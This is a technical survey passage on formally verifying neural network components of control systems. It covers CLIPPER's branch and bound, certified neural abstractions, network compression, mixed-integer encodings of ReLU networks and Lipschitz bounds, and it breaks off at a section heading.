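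Attention turns scores into weights using softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. With two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is e^s₁/(e^s₁ + e^s₂). If both scores lie in [−1, 1], the true weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Interval propagation gives [0.37, 2.72] for each exponential and [0.74, 5.44] for their sum, and dividing these ranges gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the formula as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)) recovers the exact range, but with more scores the shared terms are harder to track.

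The transformers in the table are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify about 60% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced the usual normalization layer, which divides by a quantity computed from each input. Yet alpha-beta-CROWN solved a smaller share of these cases than of the CIFAR-100 cases, where the networks have about forty times as many parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a proof is sound. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

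### Branch and bound over a whole control loop

A world model has to predict more than one step, and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends branch and bound to cover that. Its program, CLIPPER, unrolls the controller and the equations of motion into a single graph, encloses each nonlinear equation between linear bounds, and runs bound propagation through the whole graph. If the result is too loose, CLIPPER can split an unstable unit in the controller or the range of a state variable at any time step. It starts with the split that it estimates will improve the bound most.

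In the two problems that Akinwande and colleagues compared, cutting the state partway through gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting region into the same number of pieces.

CLIPPER was tested on twelve standard control problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. In four of them the specification is false, so the tools could only compute reachable sets. CLIPPER did this for all four and proved the specification for six of the other eight, so it handled ten problems in total. The next best tool, CORA, handled eight. On a unicycle model with four state variables and 50 steps, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13, while two solvers that encode the problem as an integer programme took 3,941 and 16,348. The wrapping effect probably explains why CLIPPER was slower than CORA here, since CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit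 loosely around a set that the unicycle's motion rotates.

No tool solved the quadrotor problem with 12 state variables and 50 steps, or a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables and 40 steps. In all twelve problems, the equations of motion are known. If a learned network replaced part of them, the unrolled graph would contain a copy of that network for every time step. A network with 30 unstable ReLUs would add 300 over ten steps, and more if the range of states widened along the way.

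### A large learned simulator as a neural component

These results are encouraging for a component like the drone's ground-effect network, which has three inputs: height, speed and thrust. The image generator in the table has five inputs, and verifiers could answer nearly every question about versions with up to 68 million parameters, including some built from transformers. Each question covered only a small range of each input, so a proof about the whole landing would require answering many questions. Still, an engineer with a three-input component probably doesn't have to keep it very small.

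A simulator that predicts the next camera frame from the current one is harder to verify. Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so a verifier can't cover all the frames a robot might see with small neighbourhoods like those in the image benchmarks. Splitting ReLUs doesn't have this problem, but larger neighbourhoods make more of them unstable. The generator benchmark suggests describing each image by a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead and some noise variables, and doing the proof over those. The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce.

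Verification also takes longer when more outputs must be bounded. A robustness proof for a classifier only has to show that the right label keeps the highest score. To bound the next state, CLIPPER's basic mode runs one search for the lower limit and another for the upper limit of every state variable, at every time step. A predicted frame with 3,072 values would need 6,144 searches per step, which would take about a week on one graphics processor at 100 seconds each. More processors would shorten this, and a specification that covers only a few quantities in the frame would need fewer searches.

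Undecided cases are also a bigger problem in a safety proof than in a competition. If a verifier splits the states of a world model into 10,000 cells and fails to decide 6% of them, the proof has to treat those 600 cells as possibly unsafe. The engineers would have to keep the system out of them, or hand over to a backup controller when it enters one.

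## Small networks and certified compression

When a large network is too hard to verify, engineers can verify a small one that behaves almost the same, as long as they prove a limit on how much the two differ and allow for that difference. The method also works in the simpler case of replacing written equations that are hard for a verifier to handle.

### Neural abstractions

Suppose a state x changes at a known rate f(x), and a small network N approximates f. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, call N a *neural abstraction* of f over a region X, with error bound e, if

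|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ e for every x in X.

The verifier then analyses a different system, whose rate of change is N(x) + d, where the disturbance d can take any value up to e in size at any moment. If this second system is safe, so is the real one. Along any path that the real system follows within X, the difference f(x) − N(x) never exceeds e in size, so the second system can follow the same path with d equal to that difference. The second system may be unsafe even when the real one is safe, because some disturbances may push it into a bad state that the real system never reaches.

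The error bound e serves the same purpose here as the model error of the drone's ground-effect network, but it is proved rather than measured. The proof is possible because f is written down.

Approximating known equations with a ReLU network can make a system easier to verify, because the network is linear on each of its pieces and verifiers are much better at linear systems. Abate and colleagues compared their method with a mature tool that works on the nonlinear equations directly. On a system with a sine of an exponential, the tool's error blew up before the end of the time period being checked, while their method proved safety in 308 seconds. The tool also failed on three systems containing square or cube roots, each of which their method settled in under a minute. On a jet engine model, however, the tool took 1.3 seconds and their method took 215.

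Their networks had only 10 to 28 units. To prove the error bound, they used dReal, an SMT solver for real numbers (a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula). It searched for a point where the error exceeded e. If it found one, they added the point to the training data, retrained the network and searched again. The search took the most time because the solver had to handle the nonlinear equations and the ReLUs together.

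### How the certification loop works

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, avoid this by replacing f with a straight line on each of many small boxes. The loop runs as follows:

1. On a box with centre c, compute the tangent to f at c and a range R that provably contains everything the tangent leaves out. Together these are a first-order Taylor model.
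2. If R is wider than e, halve the box and start again.
3. Otherwise, ask a network verifier whether N can stray too far above or below the tangent, given R. They used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex.
4. If it can't, the box is certified. If the verifier finds a point where N strays too far, compute f and N there. A true gap above e is a real violation, and the program marks the box as uncertified. A smaller gap means that the Taylor model was too crude, so halve the box and start again.

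One test system is a water tank whose level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. The network must approximate this rate to within 0.007. On the box from 3 to 5, the tangent at 4 is −0.5 − 0.25(x − 4), and the curve rises up to 0.018 above it. This exceeds 0.007, so the program halves the box. On the half from 3 to 4, the curve rises at most 0.0051 above the tangent at 3.5. A network that stays between 0.0019 below this tangent and 0.007 above it is therefore within 0.007 of the curve. Checking that the network stays in this range involves only a ReLU network and a straight line. Near x = 0.1 the curve bends about 250 times as sharply as at x = 4, so the boxes there have to be about 16 times narrower.

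The program treats each output separately and splits the region into boxes, mostly along the variables that make the Taylor model inaccurate. Where an equation is linear, one box can cover the whole region.

Mathiesen and colleagues certified networks with three layers of 64 units on all ten of their test systems. The largest, a spacecraft with five state variables and two controls, took 94.5 seconds on a desktop computer. dReal hit its one-hour limit on eight of the ten systems, and on the water tank it took 459 seconds, while their method took 0.56. The paper gives no error bound for the spacecraft, which makes its time hard to interpret because looser bounds are quicker to certify.

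### What small size costs in accuracy

For six of the systems, Mathiesen and colleagues also certified the small networks from the earlier work, so readers can compare the errors of the two sizes. The larger networks all have 192 units.

| System | Units in small network | Proved error, small | Time | Proved error, 192 units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 0.097 | 0.02 s | 0.007 | 0.56 s |
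| Jet engine | 26 | 0.039 | 4.35 s | 0.012 | 19.3 s |
| Steam governor | 12 | 0.105 | 0.18 s | 0.060 | 69.5 s |
| Sine of an exponential | 28 | 0.112 | 0.23 s | 0.040 | 3.9 s |
| Square root | 10 | 0.110 | 0.03 s | 0.030 | 2.1 s |
| Cube root | 22 | 0.081 | 0.08 s | 0.020 | 11.9 s |

The benefit of adding units varies a lot between systems. For the water tank, using 16 times as many units cut the error bound by a factor of 14. For the steam governor, extra units cut the bound by less than half and multiplied the certification time by almost 400. The researchers chose these bounds before certifying them, so the true errors may be smaller.

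The networks are also far from the best possible for their size. Eight straight pieces can approximate the water-tank curve to within 0.007, and a network needs only eight ReLUs to represent them. Two pieces can approximate it to within 0.097. So in one dimension, much of the error that seems to come from a network's small size comes from training, which doesn't find the best small network.

Keeping a network small limits its accuracy more when it has more input variables. Cutting the error of its linear pieces to a quarter requires halving their width, which takes twice as many pieces with one variable and up to 128 times as many with seven.

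After certifying N, someone still has to prove that the system N(x) + d is safe. Abate and colleagues found that large numbers of linear pieces slowed this second proof, and their largest abstraction had just 32. Mathiesen and colleagues stop once they have certified the error, so their results don't show how much harder the second proof becomes with 192 units.

### Certifying a whole trajectory

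A network can also predict many steps at once. Mathiesen and colleagues tested one that takes the starting state of a two-variable system and outputs its next 50 states, 0.02 time units apart. It converts the starting state into a longer list of numbers, advances that list by repeatedly multiplying it by a fixed matrix, and converts each result back. If all 50 predicted states are within a tolerance of 0.1, the error doesn't compound over those steps, because the network computes each state directly from the starting state.

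After training, the mean squared error was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, which is below the tolerance of 0.1. The certification loop still found 29 violations in under three minutes. All of them came from two starting states near a corner of the region, with violations at several points along each trajectory. Two bad starting states barely change an average over thousands of trajectories, but they are enough to make a safety proof fail.

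The loop certified 99.03% of the region. Each remaining box contains a violation, though other points in it may be fine. Retraining with more data near the corners would probably help. The check was possible because this system has an exact solution to compare with.

### Compressing a network that learned the Lorenz system

If f is itself a large network, the same loop certifies a compressed copy. Mathiesen and colleagues tried this with the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations from a simplified model of atmospheric convection. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units (4,205,571 parameters) on simulated trajectories to predict the state 0.02 time units ahead. They then trained a second network, with five layers of 128 units (66,947 parameters), to copy the first, using only the first network's outputs at random points in the region.

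A ReLU network has kinks, so the Taylor error formula doesn't apply to it. The program instead used linear bound propagation to bound the large network between two linear functions on each box. Certifying that the two networks never differ by more than 0.6 in any variable took 89 hours and 13 minutes and required 3,504,327 boxes. This fits a pattern that *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes for abstractions in general, in which the best algorithms produce either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly.

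The region runs from −30 to 30 in x and y and from 0 to 60 in z, so the allowance of 0.6 is 1% of the range of each variable. But it applies to a single short step, in which the state may hardly move. In one step from the point (10, 10, 30), x barely changes, y falls by about 0.6 and z rises by about 0.4, so the allowance there is as large as the motion that the network is supposed to predict.

It also accumulates. *Time series reconstructing using calibrated reservoir computing* puts the Lorenz system's average rate of divergence at about 0.89, so small differences grow by about 1.8% per step. Suppose the proved range grows at this rate, the verifier adds no looseness, and the starting state is known exactly. With 0.6 added on each side at every step, the range is 29 wide after 20 steps and 60 wide after 36, when it fills the region. A real proof would give a wider range because it has to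 allow for the fastest growth, not the average.

A gap of 0.6 is therefore close to useless for predicting the Lorenz system over any length of time. It could still be small enough for a proof that needs only one step, if the set of safe states had a margin of more than 0.6 at its edges.

Part of the gap may come from the proof being loose, so the true largest difference could be smaller. Size alone doesn't explain the gap. The model in *Next generation reservoir computing* has only 84 fitted weights, applied to recent values of the variables and their products, and it forecast the Lorenz system with a normalized error of 0.0024 over the time in which small differences grow about 2.7-fold. This error is an average along typical paths, and keeping it low is a much weaker requirement than bounding the error at every point of a box. But the Lorenz equations contain products of variables, which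 a tiny model with built-in products can match in a way that a generic ReLU network can't.

### Which system the proof is about

The certificate says that the small network stays within 0.6 of the large one. It says nothing about how far either is from the Lorenz equations, let alone from a real atmosphere. To get from the small network to the real system, one has to add the two gaps:

error of small network ≤ error of large network + 0.6.

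Nobody proved a bound on the first term on the right, which is the large network's error. If the large network has learned something false, the certificate guarantees only that the small network approximates the same false behavior. This is easy to forget because the large network takes the place of f in the definition of a neural abstraction. Neural abstractions of known equations don't have this problem, and for the Lorenz system one could certify a small network against the equations directly. But the benchmark stands in for cases without known equations, where the large network's error is the hardest term to determine.

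*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes a similar point about replacing part of a transformer with something a solver can handle. The solver's proof applies to the replacement, and it holds for the original part only on inputs where someone has checked that the two agree.

This problem does not arise when the large network is a controller, because the network is itself the system that needs verifying. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao (2023) replaced a cruise controller that had five layers of 20 units with one that had two layers of 5. They joined the two networks into one that outputs their difference, and bounded that difference once, at 1.0234 units of acceleration. The verifier then used only the small controller for all 300 time steps, and computing the reachable set took 1.1 seconds instead of 12.4.

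They widen the small controller's range by half the gap between the two networks on each side, but the margin should be the full gap, 1.0234. If one network always output 0 and the other always 1, the gap would be 1, and widening by a half would not reach the second network's output. Over the three seconds they analyse, an extra acceleration of 1.0234 moves the car about 3.3 metres and adds about 2.6 metres per second to its speed, which lengthens the required distance between the cars by another 3.6 metres. The cars start with about 31 metres more than they need, which is enough to cover even this crude margin.

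Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, design the margin in from the start. Their original controller solves an optimization problem at every step, which is slow, so they train a network to imitate it. They first make the controller robust to any error up to a chosen e, and then require the network to meet that bound. For the proof, they use the fact that neither function can change faster than its Lipschitz constant allows:

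error at x ≤ error at the nearest training point + (L₁ + L₂) × distance to that point.

If both constants are 5, the error at the training points is 0.05, and e is 0.1, then every state must lie within 0.005 of a training point. With one variable running from −1 to 1, that takes 200 points. With four, as in the chemical reactor used to test the method, a regular grid would need 1.6 billion.

This inequality could also bound the model error of a network that approximates unknown physics, such as the drone's ground effect. Doing so would require measurements on a fine enough grid and an assumed Lipschitz constant for the real force.

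### Why proving two networks close can be as hard as verifying the large one

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within e of each other is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is exactly as hard as proving a property of one network. For example, if the small network always outputs zero, proving that the large one stays within e of it means proving that the large network's output stays between −e and e, which is an ordinary verification question. A method that could always prove closeness quickly could therefore also verify large networks quickly. In practice, proving closeness can be harder than verifying one network, because the verifier has to split the ReLUs of both.

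Compression therefore still requires analysing the large network. In the Lorenz case, the program had to bound all 4.2 million parameters on each of the boxes. But this analysis happens only once, and every later proof can use the small network. If only one proof is needed, verifying the large network directly may take less computation.

When the two networks have similar weights, a verifier can bound the difference between them directly instead of bounding each one separately. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(10x) ranges over [0, 10] and ReLU(10.1x) over [0, 10.1], so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 10.1. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.1, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1. *NeuroDiff* (2020) bounds the difference between two networks this way, one layer at a time. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024),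 in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, combined the idea with zonotopes. Their tool was typically over 300 times as fast as alpha-beta-CROWN on networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, which they had compressed by removing weights.

The shortcut depends on each unit in one network having a counterpart in the other. A small network trained from scratch to copy a large one, like the Lorenz copy, has no such counterparts, so the differences between their units are as large as the units' values, and tracking them doesn't help. A network made by deleting weights from the large one is easier to certify, but it keeps much of the original structure.

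Some reductions need no separate proof that the smaller network stays close to the original. In the two-unit network from the hand calculation, the first ReLU always outputs x, so replacing it with x gives the same function with one ReLU fewer. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) automates this for every stable ReLU, and the reduced network matches the original exactly over the given inputs. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) also merges units that behave almost alike and adds an error bound for each merge, so a safety proof for the reduced network also covers the original. Removing stable units reduces the computation in each step of the verifier but not the number of ReLUs it has to split.

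## Piecewise-linear networks

As long as none of its units switches on or off, a ReLU network computes an *affine* function, which is a linear function plus a constant. Designers who use only ReLUs can therefore analyse a whole model over many time steps, using programs for systems that switch between linear modes or solvers for optimization problems with binary variables.

### An affine function on each polyhedron

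A unit in the first layer computes z = w·x + b from the input x and outputs max(z, 0). The points where z = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line if x has two components and a plane if it has three. The unit is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other, so each setting corresponds to a half-space. Fixing every first-layer unit as on or off restricts the input to the overlap of these half-spaces, which is a convex polyhedron. The first layer is affine inside this polyhedron, so the second layer's units also switch at flat boundaries there, and the same holds for every later layer.

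For a network with one hidden layer, N(x) = V·ReLU(Wx + b) + c, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. On the polyhedron for that pattern,

N(x) = (V·D·W)x + V·D·b + c.

In the two-unit network from the hand calculation, only the first unit is on between 0 and 1, so the slope is 1. Between 1 and 2 both are on, so the slope is 1 − 2 = −1.

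H units have 2^H on/off patterns, but most are impossible. In the two-unit network, the second unit can't be on while the first is off, since x would have to be above 1 and below 0. Abate and colleagues list the possible patterns with a tree search. They take the units one at a time and solve a small linear program for each setting, on or off, to check whether any input allows it together with the settings already chosen. If none does, they drop that branch. Only 8 of the 67 million patterns for their 26-unit jet engine network can occur.

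### From a network to a hybrid automaton

A *hybrid automaton* is a model of something that moves continuously but also switches between a finite number of modes, such as a room with a heater that turns on and off. Abate and colleagues convert a neural abstraction, a small network with a proved error bound e on a system's rate of change, into a hybrid automaton in three steps:

- Each polyhedron becomes a mode, and the system can stay in that mode only while its state lies in the polyhedron.
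- In each mode the state changes at the rate given by the affine formula, plus an unknown error of at most e.
- Where two polyhedra touch, the system can pass from one mode to the other without a jump in its state.

Suppose the two-unit network gives the rate of change of x exactly, so x changes at the rate x up to 1 and at the rate 2 − x when x is above 1. Starting from 0.5, the state is 0.5·e^t until it reaches 1 at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and 2 − e^(−(t − ln 2)) after that. Both formulas are exact, so there is no error from simulating the motion in small time steps.

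A proof has to follow a whole set of states, which is harder than following a single state. If x can start anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], the top of the range crosses into the second mode at time 0.51 and the bottom at time 0.92. Between those times, the tool has to track part of the set in each mode. With many modes, the set can split repeatedly, and Abate and colleagues point out that tools for hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes.

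### One binary variable per ReLU

A solver can also represent all the pieces at once, without listing them. Take a single ReLU, y = max(z, 0), whose input is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Introduce a variable d that can only be 0 or 1, and require

- y ≥ z and y ≥ 0,
- y ≤ z − l(1 − d),
- y ≤ u·d.

If d = 1, y must be at least z and at most z, so y = z, which is possible only when z ≥ 0. If d = 0, y must be 0, which is possible only when z ≤ 0. These constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A problem with linear constraints, a linear objective and some whole-number variables is a *mixed-integer linear program*, and industry has long used general-purpose solvers for such problems.

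The solver starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on y are then equal at d = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, so before any splitting the encoding is as loose as the triangle. How loose it is depends heavily on l and u. At z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, y can reach 0.5 in the relaxed problem if the bounds are −1 and 1, and 50 if they are −100 and 100.

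### Planning and proving with a learned model

In *Nonlinear Hybrid Planning with Deep Net Learned Transition Models* (2017), Say, Wu and colleagues used this encoding to plan with learned models. They trained ReLU networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, using 100,000 simulated steps for each of three problems: controlling reservoirs, heating a building and crossing a floor that is slippery in the middle. They then wrote out the network's constraints once for every time step, feeding the output of each copy into the next, and used a solver to find the actions with the highest total reward. They noted that a list of the network's linear pieces would grow exponentially with its size, whereas the encoding needs only one binary variable per ReLU per step.

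Small networks lost little accuracy in these problems. One hidden layer cut the squared error of a purely linear model by 99% for the reservoirs and by 27% for heating. A second layer increased the error for both and helped only on the slippery floor, where it cut the error to a fifth. With plans of 8 to 20 steps, the solver beat hand-written rules in 8 of 12 cases. Deleting the smallest 15% of the weights sped up the solver in 11 of the 12 cases, by as much as 80%, and the plans were less than 5% worse for the reservoirs and no worse for the other two problems.

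Changing the objective turns the planner into a verifier. The drone's equation for vertical motion is linear in the thrust, the gust and the network's output, so it can go into the program unchanged. An engineer would leave the starting height, the speed and the gusts free within their ranges, add a variable between −e and e at each step for the model error, and maximize the touchdown speed. The solver keeps a proved upper limit on this speed and lowers it as it splits the problem into cases, so it can stop as soon as the limit falls below 0.5 m/s.

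Nonlinear physics needs its own enclosure. Akinwande and colleagues enclose each nonlinear equation of motion in a chain of polyhedra, which they also encode with binary variables, and solve for several steps together. The constraints can be solved backward in time as well as forward, so for the backward part of its proofs, their program requires the final state to be unsafe and solves for the smallest and largest value of each variable one or more steps earlier.

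*Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019) found that on the larger reservoir problems, the solver's plans were optimal under the network but broke the safety threshold in the simulator because of errors in the network. A planner that used gradient descent, with no guarantee of finding the best plan, did better. Optimization tends to favor plans for which the model is too optimistic. The model-error variable e protects a proof against this only if it bounds the error for those plans.

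*Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) made the networks easier for the solver by replacing some ReLUs during training with either their input or zero. On a test function with four linear pieces, the method reduced 576 ReLUs to 2 and recovered the function almost exactly. On tasks such as pushing objects and arranging a rope, networks with fewer ReLUs made slightly worse predictions, but the solver could find better plans with them, and control was best with an intermediate number of ReLUs. The controller could work with the worse predictions because it observed the result of each action and replanned. A proof about future steps gets no such corrections, so the best number of ReLUs for a proof may be larger.

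They also took l and u from the values that appeared when they ran their data through the network, which is fine for planning but unsound for a proof. Suppose z stays between −1 and 1 on the data, but some other state produces z = 1.5. The constraints then require y to be at least 1.5 and at most 1, which is impossible, so the solver excludes that state from the proof even if it is dangerous.

Mixed-integer solvers also often run out of time. *BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested one on 36 combinations of network size and planning horizon for a robot pushing an object. Within 300 seconds, the solver found the best plan for 6, a worse plan for 3 and no plan for 27. The paper's own method handled more than 500,000 network parameters over 20 planning steps. However, it is fast partly because it estimates the range of each unit from samples, so it can't prove anything. For proofs, sound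 branch and bound with bound propagation is a more promising replacement for mixed-integer solvers, because CLIPPER was much faster than the integer-programming tools on the unicycle model.

### Comparing piecewise-constant, ReLU and sigmoid networks

A designer could use a network whose output is constant on each piece instead of a ReLU network, which makes each mode as simple as possible. In *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) compared such networks with ReLU and sigmoid networks. They trained each kind to approximate known equations, proved a bound on its error, and computed the reachable set over one second with a tool suited to it. The table gives averages over ten runs. The error is the sum of the bounds for all variables, and the times exclude training and certification.

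| System (number of variables) | Error, constant | Error, ReLU | Error, sigmoid | Time, constant | Time, ReLU | Time, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank (1) | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 4.4 s |
| Square root (2) | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 69.0 s |
| Cube root (2) | 1.97 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 16.0 s | 4.4 s | 265.8 s |
| Water tank (4) | 2.57 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 15.8 s | 0.13 s | 29.9 s |
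| Trained neural network (2) | 1.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.6 s | 0.04 s | 76.8 s |

The piecewise-constant networks were the simplest, but on three of the five systems they were slower than the ReLU networks. Edwards and colleagues attribute this to the piecewise-constant networks' larger errors. On the cube-root system, an error of 1.97 is about 1 for each variable. Over one second, an error of 1 in either direction can widen each variable's range by 2, which is the full width of the region. The reachable set could then touch nearly all of the network's pieces (73 on average). Edwards and colleagues also proved a separate, often smaller error bound for each piece, so the ranges probably grew less than this.

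Poor training explains much of this error. A step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent doesn't work on it, and Edwards and colleagues used a short gradient-free search instead. For the cube-root system, an 8 × 8 grid with one constant in each cell would have an error of about 0.67, a third of the error of their networks, which had slightly more pieces. On the four-variable water tank, the best single constant has an error of 2.0, lower than their networks' average of 2.57. A better training method might therefore make piecewise-constant models competitive, at least for systems with few variables.

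The comparison between ReLU and sigmoid networks is more informative. The ReLU networks' errors were at most 2.3 times as large as the sigmoid networks', and their reachable sets took at most a fiftieth of the time to compute. Some of the difference in time may come from the tools, since SpaceEx, which specialises in linear modes, analysed the ReLU networks, and Flow*, which handles general nonlinear equations, analysed the sigmoid networks. The averages also leave out a few failed runs, including two for the sigmoid networks on the cube-root system.

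The system approximated in the table's last row is itself a network with three hidden layers of tanh units. Flow* needed 205 seconds to compute the tanh network's reachable set directly. Training a small ReLU network, certifying it and computing its reachable set took 18 seconds on average, but the resulting set is coarser.

### How the number of pieces grows

The number of pieces can double with each layer. Let

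g(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. Applying g twice gives a graph with two peaks and four pieces, and applying it ten times gives 1,024 pieces from only ten ReLUs. The ten applications could be ten layers of one network or ten time steps of a world model that contains one copy of g. A hybrid automaton for the single-step model needs two modes, and the encoding for ten steps needs ten binary variables, but in the worst case either tool may still have to work through all 1,024 cases.

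It also grows with the number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer of H units and n inputs has at most

C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, n)

pieces, where C(H, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from H. With 12 units this is 13 pieces for one input, 79 for two and 2,510 for six. Trained networks usually stay far below the limit. For a water tank with six variables, Edwards and colleagues used 16 ReLUs, which could produce 14,893 pieces, and got between 11 and 25.

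In that case the slow step was proving the error bound, not handling the network's pieces. Computing the reachable set took 0.26 seconds on average, while proving the error bound took 323 seconds on average and 1,619 in the slowest run that finished. Three runs hit the half-hour limit. For small ReLU networks, then, checking accuracy over a region with many variables can become impractical well before analysing the pieces does.

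### What straight pieces lose on smooth systems

A pendulum behaves almost linearly when its swings are small, but a swing of half a radian takes about 1.6% longer than a tiny one. Suppose a ReLU network replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation, and one linear piece covers all angles up to half a radian. That piece can match the sine to within 0.01, but every swing inside it takes the same time. Two real pendulums that start together, one barely moving and one swinging half a radian, are half a swing apart after about 32 swings, while the model keeps them in step. More pieces reduce this error, but a smooth network needs fewer units to reduce it by the same amount. In Edwards and colleagues' tests on the one-variable water tank, 4 sigmoid units had a smaller error than 12 ReLUs.

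For some uses, the accuracy lost by using a ReLU network hardly matters. *Hamiltonian Primal-Dual Policy Reinforcement Learning for Derivative-Free Model-Based Control* (2026) solves a treatment-planning problem once with the known smooth equations and once with a ReLU network trained to imitate them. With the network, the states and doses were slightly further from a reference solution, but the treatment policy was similar. The reported errors are averages along one planned course of treatment, so the worst error over the whole region could be larger.

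ReLU networks also assume a continuous state. For models with discrete states, *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (2018) used binarized networks.

### Piecewise-linear models learned from data

Researchers who reconstruct the behaviour of brains, climates or chaotic circuits from measurements often choose piecewise-linear models even though nobody is asking them for a safety proof. A *piecewise-linear recurrent network* predicts the next state z′ from the current state z by

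z′ = Az + Wφ(z) + h,

where φ applies a ReLU to some components of z and leaves the others alone. The number of pieces is at most 2^P, where P is the number of components with a ReLU, however many components there are. An *almost-linear* network keeps P small. With 30 components and 3 ReLUs, for example, it has at most 8 pieces.

Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extended these models to continuous time in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*. Within each piece, the state has an exact formula, as in the two-mode example above. Their algorithm finds when a ReLU first switches, then continues with the formula for the next piece. They can also find every resting point by solving one linear equation per piece and keeping each solution only if it lies in the piece it was solved for. Checking every piece means solving 2^P equations, so they suggest a heuristic search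 when P is large.

According to Brändle and colleagues, piecewise-linear recurrent networks are the state of the art for this kind of reconstruction, and neural networks that define smooth differential equations don't perform as well. So the restriction doesn't seem to hurt performance here, but performance is measured by how well a model reproduces a system's long-term statistics, such as how often the system visits each part of its range. A safety proof needs a different standard, because a model can reproduce those statistics well and still have a large error at a few states.

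Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, show how simple such a model can be. They started from DynaMix, a network of about 10,000 parameters that combines several almost-linear networks and can continue a short recording of a system it has never seen. They removed one part after another, and what remained was a rule with one or two parameters that still gave highly competitive reconstructions. In its one-parameter form, the rule finds the recorded point c nearest to the current state z, looks up the point c⁺ that followed c in the recording, and predicts

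z′ = c⁺ + α(z − c).

This rule is affine on each region of states that share the same nearest recorded point, so it has only as many pieces as there are recorded points. The distance from z′ to c⁺ is α times the distance from z to c, so if α is between 0 and 1 the state never moves further from the recording. If the real system differs from the rule by at most e at each step and α is below 1, a real state that starts within e/(1 − α) of the recorded points stays within that distance forever. This bound, which is 0.1 when e = 0.01 and α = 0.9, can be calculated without running a verifier.

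However, with α below 1 the rule pulls nearby states within a piece together, so it can't reproduce chaos, in which nearby states move apart. Hemmer and colleagues prove that α above 1 can produce bounded chaos, but this depends on how the recorded points are arranged, so the simple argument no longer works.

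## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Hemmer and colleagues' one-parameter rule needed no verifier because α limits how far apart two nearby states can be after a step. A neural network can have the same kind of limit. If its output can't change faster than a known rate, evaluating it once gives a range that contains its output for every nearby input.

### A range from one evaluation

A function f has a *Lipschitz bound* of L if

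|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all inputs x and y,

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant. With one input and one output, it is the steepest slope of the graph.

To bound f over every input within a distance R of a point c, a verifier evaluates f(c), and every output then lies between f(c) − L·R and f(c) + L·R. The two-unit network from the hand calculation has slopes of 1 and −1, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1. For x in [0, 2], c = 1, R = 1 and f(1) = 1, so the bounds are [0, 2]. These match the bounds from the untuned linear relaxation and are much tighter than the [−2, 2] from interval propagation.

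An input range of width 2R gives an output range of width 2L·R, so the certified growth factor is L. The looseness k, the amount by which L exceeds the true factor s, can be large because a single constant has to cover the steepest point in the region. If the ground effect changes by 5 newtons per metre just above the floor and hardly at all at a height of two metres, the verifier still has to allow for 5 newtons per metre at two metres.

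With several inputs, the points within R of c form a ball. Balls avoid one cause of the wrapping effect. A rotation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the eight turns of 45 degrees that made the box 16 times as wide leave a ball the same size. However, enclosing a box in a ball adds points that were not in the box. The smallest ball around a box with n equal sides has a radius of √n times half a side, which is 1.7 times for the drone's three inputs and 55 times for an image with 3,072 values. The drone's inputs also have different units, so someone has to decide how many metres of height count as much as one newton of thrust before |x − y| is meaningful.

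### Multiplying the constants of the layers

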